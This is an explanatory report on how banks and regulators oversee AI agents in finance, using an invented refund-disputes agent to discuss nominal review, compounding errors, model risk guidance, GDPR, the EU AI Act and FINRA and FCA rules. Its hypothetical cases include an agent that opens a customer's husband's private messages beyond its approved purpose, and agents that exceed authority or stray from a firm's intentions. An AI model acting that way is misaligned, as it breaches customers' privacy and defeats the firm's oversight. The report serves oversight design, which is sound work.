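# Human oversight of AI agents in regulated finance: matching it to autonomy, complexity and materiality

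## What AI agents do in financial firms and what human oversight means

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools, with limited human intervention. A tool is anything the agent can call to read data or act, such as a customer database, an email system or a payment interface. Banks, insurers and investment firms have begun to give agents work that clerks and analysts used to do. These firms hold other people's money, so public supervisors license them, inspect them and can penalise them when their controls fail. In October 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, called on firms to increase human oversight of agents, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

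Human oversight here means people's power to decide what an agent may do, see what it is doing and change the result. How much oversight an agent needs depends on the work it does.

### One dispute, step by step

Suppose a bank runs an agent that investigates customers' payment disputes and issues refunds. This disputes agent and all its figures are invented. Its goal in every case is to determine whether the customer should get a refund, pay it if so, and close the case.

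A customer writes that she does not recognise an £84 card payment. The agent drafts a short plan (find the payment, look for signs of fraud, apply the bank's rules). It retrieves her record from the customer database (step 1) and finds the payment (2). It searches for earlier payments to the same merchant and finds none (3), which suggests fraud. It then looks up the merchant and finds that the name belongs to a company that collects fees for a chain of gyms (4). It searches again under the gym's name and finds eleven monthly payments (5). Finally, it searches the customer's messages and finds one from five weeks earlier, in which she asked the bank to stop paying the gym (6).

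The bank had an instruction to stop the payments but let one through, so this was not fraud. The agent drops the rest of its first plan, reads the bank's rule on payments that go out after a cancellation (7), confirms that the gym has not already returned the money (8) and checks the customer's earlier disputes (9). It instructs the payment interface to send her £84 (10), emails her an explanation (11) and writes up the case file (12). If it had stopped investigating after step 3, it might have blocked her card and reported a fraud that had not happened.

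The disputes agent runs in a loop. The model receives the goal, a list of the available tools and a record of everything so far, and it produces text that names the next action. Ordinary software around the model reads that text, runs the tool and adds the result to the record, which goes back into the model for the next round. The loop ends when the model's output marks the case as closed or when a limit in the software stops it. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) describes the same cycle in general terms, in which an agent breaks an objective into sub-tasks, selects and calls tools, observes the intermediate results and revises its approach. That last step distinguishes agents from older automation. In a conventional workflow, programmers would have had to foresee the gym's billing company and write a branch for it, which nobody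 did for the disputes agent.

A credit-scoring model has a much narrower task than an AI agent. Its developers train it on past loans and records of which borrowers repaid, adjusting its parameters until it reliably reproduces those outcomes. For a new application, it returns a number, such as a 4% chance of default, and a loan officer or a fixed rule decides what happens next. A chatbot returns text. It does not move money itself, though a customer who relies on a wrong answer may lose money.

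These boundaries are less clear than they look. If a bank uses a credit score to refuse applications automatically, its system acts, though only once per application and only in one way. A chatbot with access to the payment interface is an agent, even if its vendor calls it something else. For oversight, a product's label matters less than what the system can do, and through which tools, before a person next makes a decision.

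### Where financial firms use agents

Financial firms already use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral (2026). The report also cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 52% of financial firms reported "active adoption" of agentic AI.

The centre counts a firm as an active adopter from the pilot stage onwards, and 29% of firms were piloting agents. Only 23% were using them beyond a trial, in the two later stages that the centre calls scaling and transforming.

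The sample was 352 firms, of which 203 were fintechs (digital-first financial companies) and 149 were traditional institutions. They answered an online questionnaire between October 2025 and January 2026. Fintechs were ahead, at 57% against 45%, but nearly all of their lead was in pilots. Past the pilot stage, the shares were 25% for fintechs and 23% for traditional institutions. That 23% is 32 firms, a small number on which to base claims about what established banks and insurers do.

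There are other reasons for caution. Participation was voluntary and firms reported on themselves. The centre warns that institutions keen on AI were probably more likely to reply, which would push the figure up. But 37% of the firms had fewer than 50 employees, and small firms reported less use of agents than larger ones (47% against 57%), so the surplus of small firms may pull it down. The share has probably also risen since the fieldwork ended in January 2026. For comparison, the centre cites a survey by the chipmaker NVIDIA in which 21% of financial institutions had put agents into production. The two figures are close, but NVIDIA sells the hardware that agents run on, so its survey is not a neutral check. A fair estimate for the start of 2026 seems to be between a fifth and a quarter of the firms that answer surveys about AI.

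It is less clear what the agents were doing, because the centre's breakdown by task covers AI of every kind. It shows that 79% of firms were at least piloting AI for process automation, 75% for software engineering, 74% for customer support, 57% for fraud detection and 54% for modelling credit risk. Four of the five most common uses were back-office functions. If agents follow the same pattern (a guess, though it fits the Reuters account), most work on internal processes and fewer make decisions about a customer's money. Some banks are clearly considering agents for such decisions. Panchmatia (2025), chief data and transformation officer of DBS Bank, lists advisory tools and credit decisions among the possible uses in *Agentic AI is here*, and writes that the bank is still exploring where agents fit.

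### The disputes agent's day

The disputes agent is one of the more consequential agents in that range because it pays out money. In an eight-hour day it handles 2,000 cases at about 12 steps each, or about 24,000 steps in total. The example assumes that every case ends in a refund to keep the arithmetic simple, though a real disputes team would reject some claims.

| Refund | Cases a day | Average refund | Total a day | Share of cases | Share of money |
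|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under £200 | 1,800 | £60 | £108,000 | 90% | 34% |
| £200 to £2,000 | 180 | £600 | £108,000 | 9% | 34% |
| Over £2,000 | 20 | £5,000 | £100,000 | 1% | 32% |
| All | 2,000 | £158 | £316,000 | 100% | 100% |

The Greek outlet InfoCom reports in *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) that the Financial Stability Board's final guidance ties the intensity of human oversight to an agent's autonomy, complexity and materiality, as well as the risk of the use and how far people can explain the system's workings.

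Autonomy is how much an agent may do between one human decision and the next. If a clerk must approve each refund before step 10, the disputes agent takes nine steps alone, all of which only read data. If no approval is required, the same model takes all twelve steps alone, including one that moves money. A firm sets an agent's autonomy through the permissions it grants and can change it later.

Complexity is how hard an agent's behaviour is to predict, test and explain, given its steps, tools, model and links to other agents. Suppose the disputes agent could pick any of four tools at each of its 12 steps, which allows 4¹², or about 16.8 million, different sequences. Most would be senseless and the agent would never produce them, but testers cannot check them all to make sure. Complexity can also change after testing. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026)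 quotes the final guidance as saying that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when it gains new tools or receives new prompts (the written instructions that steer the model).

Materiality is how much harm a wrong action could do to customers, the firm or the financial system. It depends on the size of the payment, the customer's circumstances and how often the error is repeated. A £60 refund sent to the wrong account may matter a great deal to a customer who has nothing else to live on that week. A fault in every small refund would affect 1,800 people and £108,000 in a single day, more than the total value of all 20 large refunds, and a bank that monitored only large payments would miss it.

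Autonomy, complexity and materiality need not rise together. An agent that tidies internal meeting notes could run all day without a human decision and harm almost nobody. An agent that proposes a single very large payment each month, and waits for approval, has little autonomy but high materiality. Firms therefore rate each property separately before deciding on oversight.

### Oversight that can change the outcome

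In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 55% of industry respondents named loss of human oversight as a risk of AI. But a firm can lose oversight even if it keeps a person in the process. The June 2026 consultation draft of the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls oversight nominal, or "tick-the-box" compliance, where people lack sufficient ability, authority and incentive to intervene.

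"Ability" includes two further conditions that a skilled and willing reviewer can still lack. The first is information. A reviewer at the bank may see only the line "refund £84, payment taken after cancellation", which is enough to check that the sentence makes sense. To check that it is true, she needs the customer's message and evidence that the billing company collects for the gym, because a mistaken match at step 4 would have produced an equally tidy summary.

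She also needs time. One person reviewing all 2,000 cases in eight hours would have 14.4 seconds for each, hardly enough to open the customer's message. The Cambridge centre describes a similar problem in software engineering, where it judges that the volume and speed of AI-generated code make manual review increasingly ineffective, though it gives no measurement of how many errors get through. With agents, the reviewer also has to reach the case before the money leaves. TechCentral reported that the June draft warned that agents could stray from a firm's intentions without staff being aware or able to intervene quickly.

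Ability in the narrower sense means knowing the rules on disputes and how this particular agent tends to go wrong. That knowledge can fade. The Cambridge centre uses the term "collective forgetting" for the risk that an organisation that automates a process loses the memory and skill to run it by hand. A reviewer who has never investigated a dispute is likely to be a poor judge of an investigation by another person or an agent.

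Authority means that she can refuse the refund or halt the agent without first persuading the manager whose targets depend on it. Incentive means how the bank rewards or penalises her for her decisions. If it measures her by cases cleared per hour, she is penalised for refusing but not for approving. The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions instead.

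A review that lacks any one of the five is nominal. If a team leader opens a list of the day's 2,000 refunds at five o'clock, scrolls to the bottom and clicks "approve", the bank has a record with a name, date and time. But the payments went out hours earlier, the list contains no evidence, and she has no way to get the money back, so nothing she noticed could have changed what happened to any customer that day.

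Most nominal review is less blatant than this and harder to spot from outside. The draft tells firms to investigate when people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without modification, which it calls rubber-stamping. This pattern is a good reason to investigate but weak proof on its own, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything from an agent that is right 99 times in 100.

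Oversight can be effective without a person approving every action. Panchmatia describes a system at DBS that detects high-risk transactions and automatically prompts the customer to pause and reconsider, to reduce losses to scams. He does not present it as an agent, and the account is the bank's own. Staff set the risk thresholds, decide on the wording and timing of the messages, and review the outcomes to adjust them, but they do not approve each prompt. This seems reasonable because a mistaken prompt only briefly annoys the customer, and staff can correct the threshold afterwards. By contrast, if an agent mistakenly issues a £5,000 refund, a review the next morning may improve how it handles later cases, but the recipient may already have spent the money.

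## Why oversight designed for traditional models may not transfer to agents

Banks oversaw models long before they had agents, so many will want to extend the methods they know. Model risk management is how banks inventory, validate, monitor and challenge their quantitative models. The main US reference was SR 11-7, a supervisory letter of April 2011, until the three federal banking agencies (the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, or FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued as SR 26-2, describes sound practice, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

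The agencies do not require this practice. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate change, because examiners had long treated the 2011 letter as if it were law.

### How banks manage model risk

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to input data to produce quantitative estimates. This definition covers credit-scoring models but excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without applying such theories.

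A bank begins with an inventory of the models it uses or is developing, detailed enough to show the risk of each model and of all of them together. The combined risk matters because models can share a weakness. If five credit models rely on the same forecast of house prices, a bad forecast harms the decisions made with all five.

The bank then decides how much attention each model deserves based on its materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions. The bank can often measure it, for example by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and the agencies generally consider a model riskier if it helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk. A scoring model used to decide £2 billion of mortgages is material because of its exposure, while a small model that supplies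 figures for a regulatory return may be material because of its purpose alone. If a model only forecasts queues in branches, the bank might just list it and watch for changes in its performance and use.

A model also has inherent risk, which rises with its complexity and the number and importance of its assumptions, and depends on the quality of its data. The agencies judge a model's overall risk by its inherent risk and materiality together.

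Validation tests whether a model works as expected, normally before anyone uses it. Validators check its conceptual soundness by examining the design, data and assumptions. They might object that a credit model learned only from borrowers in years of low interest rates, even if its predictions for those years were excellent. Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened. If a bank made 10,000 loans with an average predicted default risk of 4%, it would expect 400 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance alone would rarely move that total by more than about 40, so 520 defaults would suggest that the model was wrong or that the economy had worsened. Either would give the bank grounds to adjust or rebuild the model.

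Ongoing monitoring continues this work while the model is in use. Staff check whether changes in products, customers or the market have taken the model outside the conditions its developers built it for.

Effective challenge applies at every stage. It is critical analysis by people who have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed. A reviewer of the disputes agent needs similar qualities but examines one refund, whereas a challenger questions the design of the whole system.

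### Agents fall outside the US guidance

In footnote 3 of SR 26-2, the agencies exclude generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI from the guidance because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". They say a bank should use its own risk management to decide how to govern and control anything the guidance does not cover. The agencies therefore still expect a bank to govern the disputes agent, and the bank still has legal duties to its customers, but it has no agreed method to follow.

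The guidance still covers conventional machine learning. If the disputes agent used a conventional fraud score, the guidance would apply to the score but not to the agent that decides how to act on it.

American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* supports the exclusion but objects that the agencies put nothing in place of the old framework. It predicts that examiners will ask banks about testing and effective challenge anyway. That prediction has held up fairly well. In a Reuters story of 13 October 2026, carried by Khaleej Times as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, unnamed sources said the three US agencies were asking banks what limits they place on autonomous systems, how they approve and audit agents' actions, and how they could shut agents down. The agencies declined to comment.

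The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said that the agencies planned to issue a joint request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents. Searches up to 4 December 2026 did not find the request, though they may have missed it. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC has separately asked for comments on its examinations of banks' information technology, in a document that mentions agentic AI. But that request comes from one agency and has a different subject.

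The OCC has since filled part of the gap for its own examiners. Its bulletin of 4 November, *Super Intelligence* (2026), introduced a framework for examining banks' use of AI. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI, and it includes the ordinary models and agents that banks already use.) The framework creates no new expectations for banks. The OCC tells examiners that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure grow. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent with permission to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

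This example may not fit the definition of a model in SR 26-2. A rules-based agent with no statistical theory behind it does not count as a model, so a bank that looked for risk only in its model inventory would miss it.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority defines a model differently in SS1/23, its 2023 statement on model risk management, which took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital. Its definition allows for qualitative outputs, so a system that produces text instead of a number can still count as a model. The authority also asks banks to consider applying the same risk management to complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions. A UK bank therefore has a clearer starting point than a US one. But the authority wrote SS1/23 before banks had much experience of agents, and validators in both countries face much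 the same practical problems.

### What the disputes agent does that a credit score does not

Model risk management suits a credit-scoring model because the model's inputs and output have a fixed form, it stays the same until someone changes it, its forecasts can be checked against later events, and it does not act on its own output. The disputes agent differs in all four respects, as some hypothetical failures illustrate.

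A validator can list all the fields that enter a credit model and vary each in turn. The input to a bank's disputes agent, however, includes whatever customers write and its tools return, and its output is a series of actions that may differ between two runs of the same case. Suppose a customer disputes a hotel bill, and the agent checks whether she was travelling by opening her husband's private messages, which its database access happens to include. It finds that the couple were at home and correctly refunds the bill. A validator who scored only the final decision would count this case as a success, even though the agent had read the messages for a purpose the bank never approved.

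Under the OCC's framework, activity outside an agent's approved purpose may count as a control failure even when the output looks reasonable, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's commentary *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Validators therefore have to examine how an agent reached its result as well as the result itself.

The agent can also change without anyone at the bank retraining it. A vendor may replace the underlying model, a colleague may reword its instructions, or a tool may return data in a new form. Suppose the supplier of the merchant database introduces a new code for money a merchant has already refunded. Conventional software would often stop with an error at an unfamiliar code, but the agent reads it at step 8 as "no refund so far" and pays the customer a second time. If this happens in 3% of cases, the bank pays 60 duplicate refunds a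 day, worth about £9,500 at the average of £158. By the next quarterly validation, 60 working days later, it would have paid 3,600 duplicate refunds, worth about £570,000.

An agent that takes inappropriate actions may still appear healthy because it stays operational. Lawyers note in National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* that the OCC draws attention to such systems. Another law firm's commentary, Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), adds that the OCC recognises that validation at a single point in time may be insufficient for systems that change. SR 26-2 does not prevent more frequent checks, since the agencies let the timing of validation depend partly on how often a model changes, but the bank may not know that anything has changed.

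An agent's decisions can also be harder to check against outcomes. A credit-model validator can wait for borrowers to repay or default, but when the disputes agent refunds £600, often no later event shows whether the claim was genuine. If word spreads that the agent refunds any customer who mentions a cancelled subscription, and 40 people a day use the story to recover payments they owed, none of them will complain. A bank hears mainly from customers it wrongly refused, so its complaint figures may even improve as the agent approves more false claims.

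Credit models have a version of this problem, because a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. For the disputes agent, the bank has to produce the missing outcomes itself by having experienced investigators rework a random sample of cases. Even then, the investigators may disagree about the right answer.

SR 26-2 describes model risk as potential harm from decisions that people or systems make with a model's output. Somebody may notice an absurd figure before the decision is made. For example, a loan officer who sees a 4% default risk for an applicant with no income can query it. The disputes agent's output at step 10 is the payment instruction itself. If it sends £5,000 to an account that a fraudster has just added to the customer's record, the money may be gone before anyone reads the next monitoring report. Banks also removed the loan officer from many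 small credit decisions years ago, but those automatic decisions follow a rule that the bank wrote in advance, whereas the agent works out for itself whom to pay and how much.

In the preliminary paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) of the Federal Reserve prove that detection cannot substitute for prevention if the harm is irreversible. Much of this conclusion follows from their assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, and a bank can make that assumption false by holding a payment until someone has checked it. Still, the result shows that if nobody can recall a payment, faster monitoring will not replace a loan officer's review beforehand.

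### How small errors add up over a case

An agent also has more chances to go wrong than a model that returns a single score. Suppose that each of the disputes agent's 12 steps has a 0.2% chance of an error that goes uncorrected. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such error in a case is 1 − 0.998¹², or about 2.4%. At 2,000 cases a day, about 47 would be flawed. The 0.2% is invented, and the result is sensitive to it.

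| Chance of an uncorrected error per step | Steps per case | Share of cases with an error | Flawed cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12 | 1.2% | 24 |
| 0.2% | 12 | 2.4% | 47 |
| 0.2% | 24 | 4.7% | 94 |
| 0.5% | 12 | 5.8% | 117 |
| 1% | 12 | 11.4% | 227 |

A tester who measured single steps would report 99.8% accuracy, but for only 0.2% of cases to contain an error, the agent would have to go wrong in only about one step in 6,000. Not every flawed case harms someone. A misspelt name in the case file at step 12 may have no effect, whereas a false match at step 4 may lead the agent to pay a claim it should have rejected.

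Assuming that an agent's mistakes are independent is convenient but probably wrong, because one mistake in a case often causes the next. If the agent matches the payment to the wrong company at step 4, it will search for the wrong name at step 5 and may misunderstand the customer's message at step 6.

The effect of knock-on errors on the calculation depends on what the 0.2% measures. If it is the chance of an error at a step when all earlier steps were correct, knock-on errors leave the 2.4% unchanged and only make the affected cases worse. If it is the average error rate over all steps, including knock-on errors, the errors cluster and fewer cases contain any. In the extreme, if an error at one step always came with errors at the other eleven, only 0.2% of cases, or 4 a day, would be flawed, and each would be wrong at every step.

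Errors that recur across cases are more dangerous than independent ones. If errors were independent, the daily number of flawed cases would stay between about 34 and 61 on roughly 19 days in 20, and the bank could employ enough people to repair the damage. But if the agent misreads a new rule, it may do so for every customer the rule applies to. The average could still be 47 a day, with no flawed cases on 19 days and about 950 on one day. A validation report that gave only the average would not distinguish the two situations.

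Nagaraj and Lee similarly find that when agents run on the same underlying model, adding more of them does not average out the risk from their shared errors. For the same reason, a second agent that checks the first may offer less protection than one would expect from its accuracy alone.

Agents can reduce the number of flawed cases by correcting themselves, as the disputes agent did when it dropped its suspicion of fraud in the gym case. The 0.2% error rate includes only mistakes left after such corrections, so the agent could be making errors at 1% of steps and catching 80% of them. If it caught only half, the remaining error rate would be 0.5% and the number of flawed cases would rise to 117 a day. If it instead made errors at 0.2% of steps before any correction and caught half, the number would fall to 24 a day.

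The agent must also correct its mistake in time, and noticing it at step 11 is too late if the agent sent the money at step 10. An agent that rereads the same message without new evidence may repeat its first interpretation. Given these uncertainties, a bank would do better to measure the error rate on whole cases and use the error rates for single steps to find where errors begin.

### How much of model risk management carries over

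Some practitioners, including the consultancy IBM Promontory, think that agents do not require a new system of governance. The consultancy's February 2026 white paper, *Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions*, recommends that banks apply model risk management continuously and connect it to operational risk management, which deals with losses from failures of people, processes and systems. It would also keep the "three lines of defence", in which the business that runs the agent, an independent risk team and internal audit have separate responsibilities. On this view, a bank analyses the agent's risk as it would a model's, but handles a wrong refund as an operational incident, much as it would a clerk's mistake.

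Before the agencies replaced the 2011 guidance, the Consumer Bankers Association (CBA, 2025), a US trade group, called it an effective foundation even for banks adopting AI. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some usable tools. Some of this support is self-interested, since banks want to avoid extra rules and IBM Promontory sells advice on risk.

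IBM Promontory and the OCC disagree less than it seems, because both expect to keep some of model risk management and change the rest. IBM Promontory considers traditional model risk approaches insufficient for new kinds of AI behaviour and asks for new ways to validate prompts, workflows and adaptive learning. Morrison Foerster's client alert *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the OCC considers certain model risk principles potentially instructive. But it also suggests that banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to how quickly a system changes, how variable its outputs are and how much it depends on a vendor.

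Effective challenge carries over to agents almost unchanged. An expert with the power to keep the disputes agent out of service is at least as useful as one who can reject a credit model. The main difficulty is pace, because a committee that meets quarterly cannot keep up with weekly changes.

The inventory still works for agents if a bank lists uses instead of models. One vendor's model might run both the disputes agent and a tool that summarises meetings, and a single entry for that model would hide the difference in risk. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC suggests that the inventory could link each system's permitted use to its owner, origin and autonomy, among other details. Steptoe points out that changing an agent's authority can change its risk even if the underlying model stays the same.

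Materiality, as SR 26-2 derives it, does not capture changes in an agent's autonomy well. If the bank stops requiring a clerk to approve every refund that the disputes agent proposes, the agent becomes more autonomous. But it still handles £316,000 a day for the same purpose, so its exposure and materiality stay about the same, and its complexity does not change. The guidance has no separate term for autonomy. A bank could stretch the guidance's broad references to a model's "use" to cover it, but a separate rating would be clearer.

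Conceptual soundness is harder to assess for an agent, especially if the bank licenses the underlying model from a vendor. In SR 26-2, the agencies already accept that vendors may withhold code and data, and that comparing a model with others may sometimes be more practical than examining its theory. Validators of the disputes agent will probably learn more from the parts the bank controls, such as the agent's tools, permissions and instructions. For example, it is much easier to verify that the agent has no access to the husband's messages than to show that an agent with access would never open them.

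A formula from credit risk may also be useful. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the money they would lose and the amount owed. For a £10,000 loan with a 4% chance of default and a loss of half the balance, the expected loss is £200. Nagaraj and Lee propose an equivalent for agents, which multiplies the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius", or how far the harm can reach. The formula is easy to adapt, but its inputs are hard to estimate for agents. A bank may have decades of default records from which to estimate the 4%, but nothing comparable for an agent it installed a few months ago. Nagaraj and Lee describe their own numbers as illustrative and say that finding real ones is an open problem.

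Model risk management is less useful when a bank needs to stop an action before it happens. More frequent validation would have caught the duplicate refunds sooner, but it would not have held back the £5,000. SR 26-2 does mention limits on a model's use, but as a control for models that a bank needs before validation is complete. Payments departments have much more experience with preventing actions. A clerk typically has a payment limit, needs a colleague's approval above it, and cannot both change a customer's account details and release the money. This supports IBM Promontory's view that banks already have much of what they need, but it also means that the model validation team cannot provide the necessary controls alone.

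## What law and supervisors require of human oversight

A bank can use its payments department's existing controls, such as payment limits and second signatures, but it does not decide alone how much human oversight is enough. Data protection law, the EU's AI Act and financial regulators' rules all impose duties, most of which predate AI agents. Some protect customers when a system makes decisions about them. Others require the firm to control its operations, or make a named manager accountable when it fails to.

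Of these sources, statutes, EU regulations and regulators' rules bind firms, and a breach can lead to fines or compensation. Guidance, examples of good practice and international reports are not binding, but a supervisor may well ask a firm why it did less than recommended.

### Decisions about individual customers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is binding across the EU, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

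A firm may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the customer explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

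A clerk's token approval does not take an automated decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In non-binding guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities explained that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The German credit agency SCHUFA had given a lender an applicant's score, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked what the score was based on, SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

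The Court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. Applicants would then have had rights against the lender, which could not explain the score, but not against the scoring company, which could explain it.

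The ruling matters for any bank that buys recommendations from a vendor's agent, because the vendor may be making decisions under Article 22. It is less clear how the ruling applies when a bank's own agent recommends and its own clerk decides. Suppose an agent recommends refusing 300 loans in a month and the clerk follows 298 of the recommendations. She made the decisions if she read the applicants' payslips and reached her own view each time, but the Court's reasoning suggests that the agent made them if she saw only its recommendations.

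A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), concerned the customer's right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If an AI agent made such a decision, the firm would seem to need a record of what the agent did in that case, since a general description of the underlying model would not explain the refusal.

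The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

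UK firms no longer need to fit most significant automated decisions into one of the three exceptions. But they must tell the customer about the decision, let her make representations, provide human intervention on request and let her contest the outcome. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive information such as health data. These could unexpectedly apply to the disputes agent, because a list of card payments may include a payment to a fertility clinic or a trade union subscription.

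The Act does not define "meaningful", although ministers can make regulations about it. Under the Act's wording, a reviewer's involvement could count as meaningful even if she agrees with the agent nearly every time, provided that she could have decided otherwise and had grounds for her view. The team leader who approves a list of 2,000 refunds after the money has gone would not meet the requirement on any sensible reading.

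The EU AI Act is binding and approaches human oversight through the design of the system. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. In finance, these are systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud, and systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Motor and home insurance are not on the list. An agent that only decides health insurance claims also seems to fall outside it, because deciding a claim is neither risk assessment nor pricing.

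Article 14 governs how providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system, must design it. People must be able to oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
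- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Nothing in this list requires bank staff to approve every credit decision. A bank could comply while letting an agent decide small loans alone, if staff could see what the agent was doing and could reverse or stop it.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers most of what makes a review effective, but the article does not mention time or incentives. A lender could give a well-trained reviewer full authority but only 14 seconds a case, and claim to have complied with the wording. A regulator might reply that "support" includes enough colleagues to share the work. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its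 logs for at least six months and tell people when it makes or helps to make decisions about them.

A bank that builds its own lending agent is both provider and deployer. A bank that buys an agent is usually only a deployer, but it takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies the system or gives it a new high-risk purpose.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the "Omnibus", a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Credit scoring and insurance systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products such as machinery has until 2 August 2028. Systems in use before the relevant date come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank would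 be unwise to rely on that exemption, because an agent may receive a new underlying model several times a year.

### Duties to control and supervise agents

The rules on individual decisions protect customers, so they do little about refunds that the disputes agent should not have paid. Financial regulators deal with such failures through broader duties of control and have generally not written new rules for agents. Algorithmic trading is an exception, because it has had detailed rules for years.

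The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokerage firms. Its Rule 3110 requires each member firm to maintain a system of supervision reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules. The rule concerns the supervision of people who work for the firm, not AI agents, so in practice the firm has to supervise whoever configures and runs an agent. In *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024), FINRA reminded members that its rules are technology-neutral and still apply when firms use generative AI, including tools from vendors.

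In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents may act without human validation or approval, go beyond the authority the user intended, and reason through so many steps that the firm struggles to trace an outcome. It also noted that a general-purpose agent may lack the specialist knowledge for the work. It suggested that firms consider, among other things, how to monitor agents' access to systems and data, where to keep a human in the loop, and how to track and restrict agents' actions.

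The report creates no new obligations. But if a broker's AI agent placed orders that no client had authorised, the firm would have to defend its supervisory system under Rule 3110. It would be hard to argue that the problem was unforeseeable, because FINRA had described it publicly.

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms treat their customers. Its binding rules already require banks to have effective processes to identify, manage and monitor risks. They also include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. For example, the bank might breach this duty if the disputes agent regularly refused claims from customers who wrote in poor English, even though no rule mentions agents.

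The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervisory work and its testing programmes for firms. As the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the FCA promised Parliament in March 2026 that it would share examples, after the House of Commons Treasury Committee had recommended more help for firms. The 20 case studies create no new requirements, and the FCA intends to update them as the technology changes.

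The examples cover tools that a firm builds, buys, receives as part of another product or gives to staff to support their decisions. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the FCA found that firms using AI responsibly clearly define human oversight and escalation triggers, which are conditions that send a matter to someone more senior or more expert. These firms also test outcomes for different kinds of customer and monitor the results after launch.

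The examples of poor practice may be more instructive. *AI in UK Financial Services*, an article by lawyers in National Law Review, reports that some firms deployed AI tools before deciding who would govern them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. Other firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve AI uses, so their records were incomplete. The FCA does not appear to have published how many firms had these problems, so the examples are useful warnings but weak evidence of how common the failures are.

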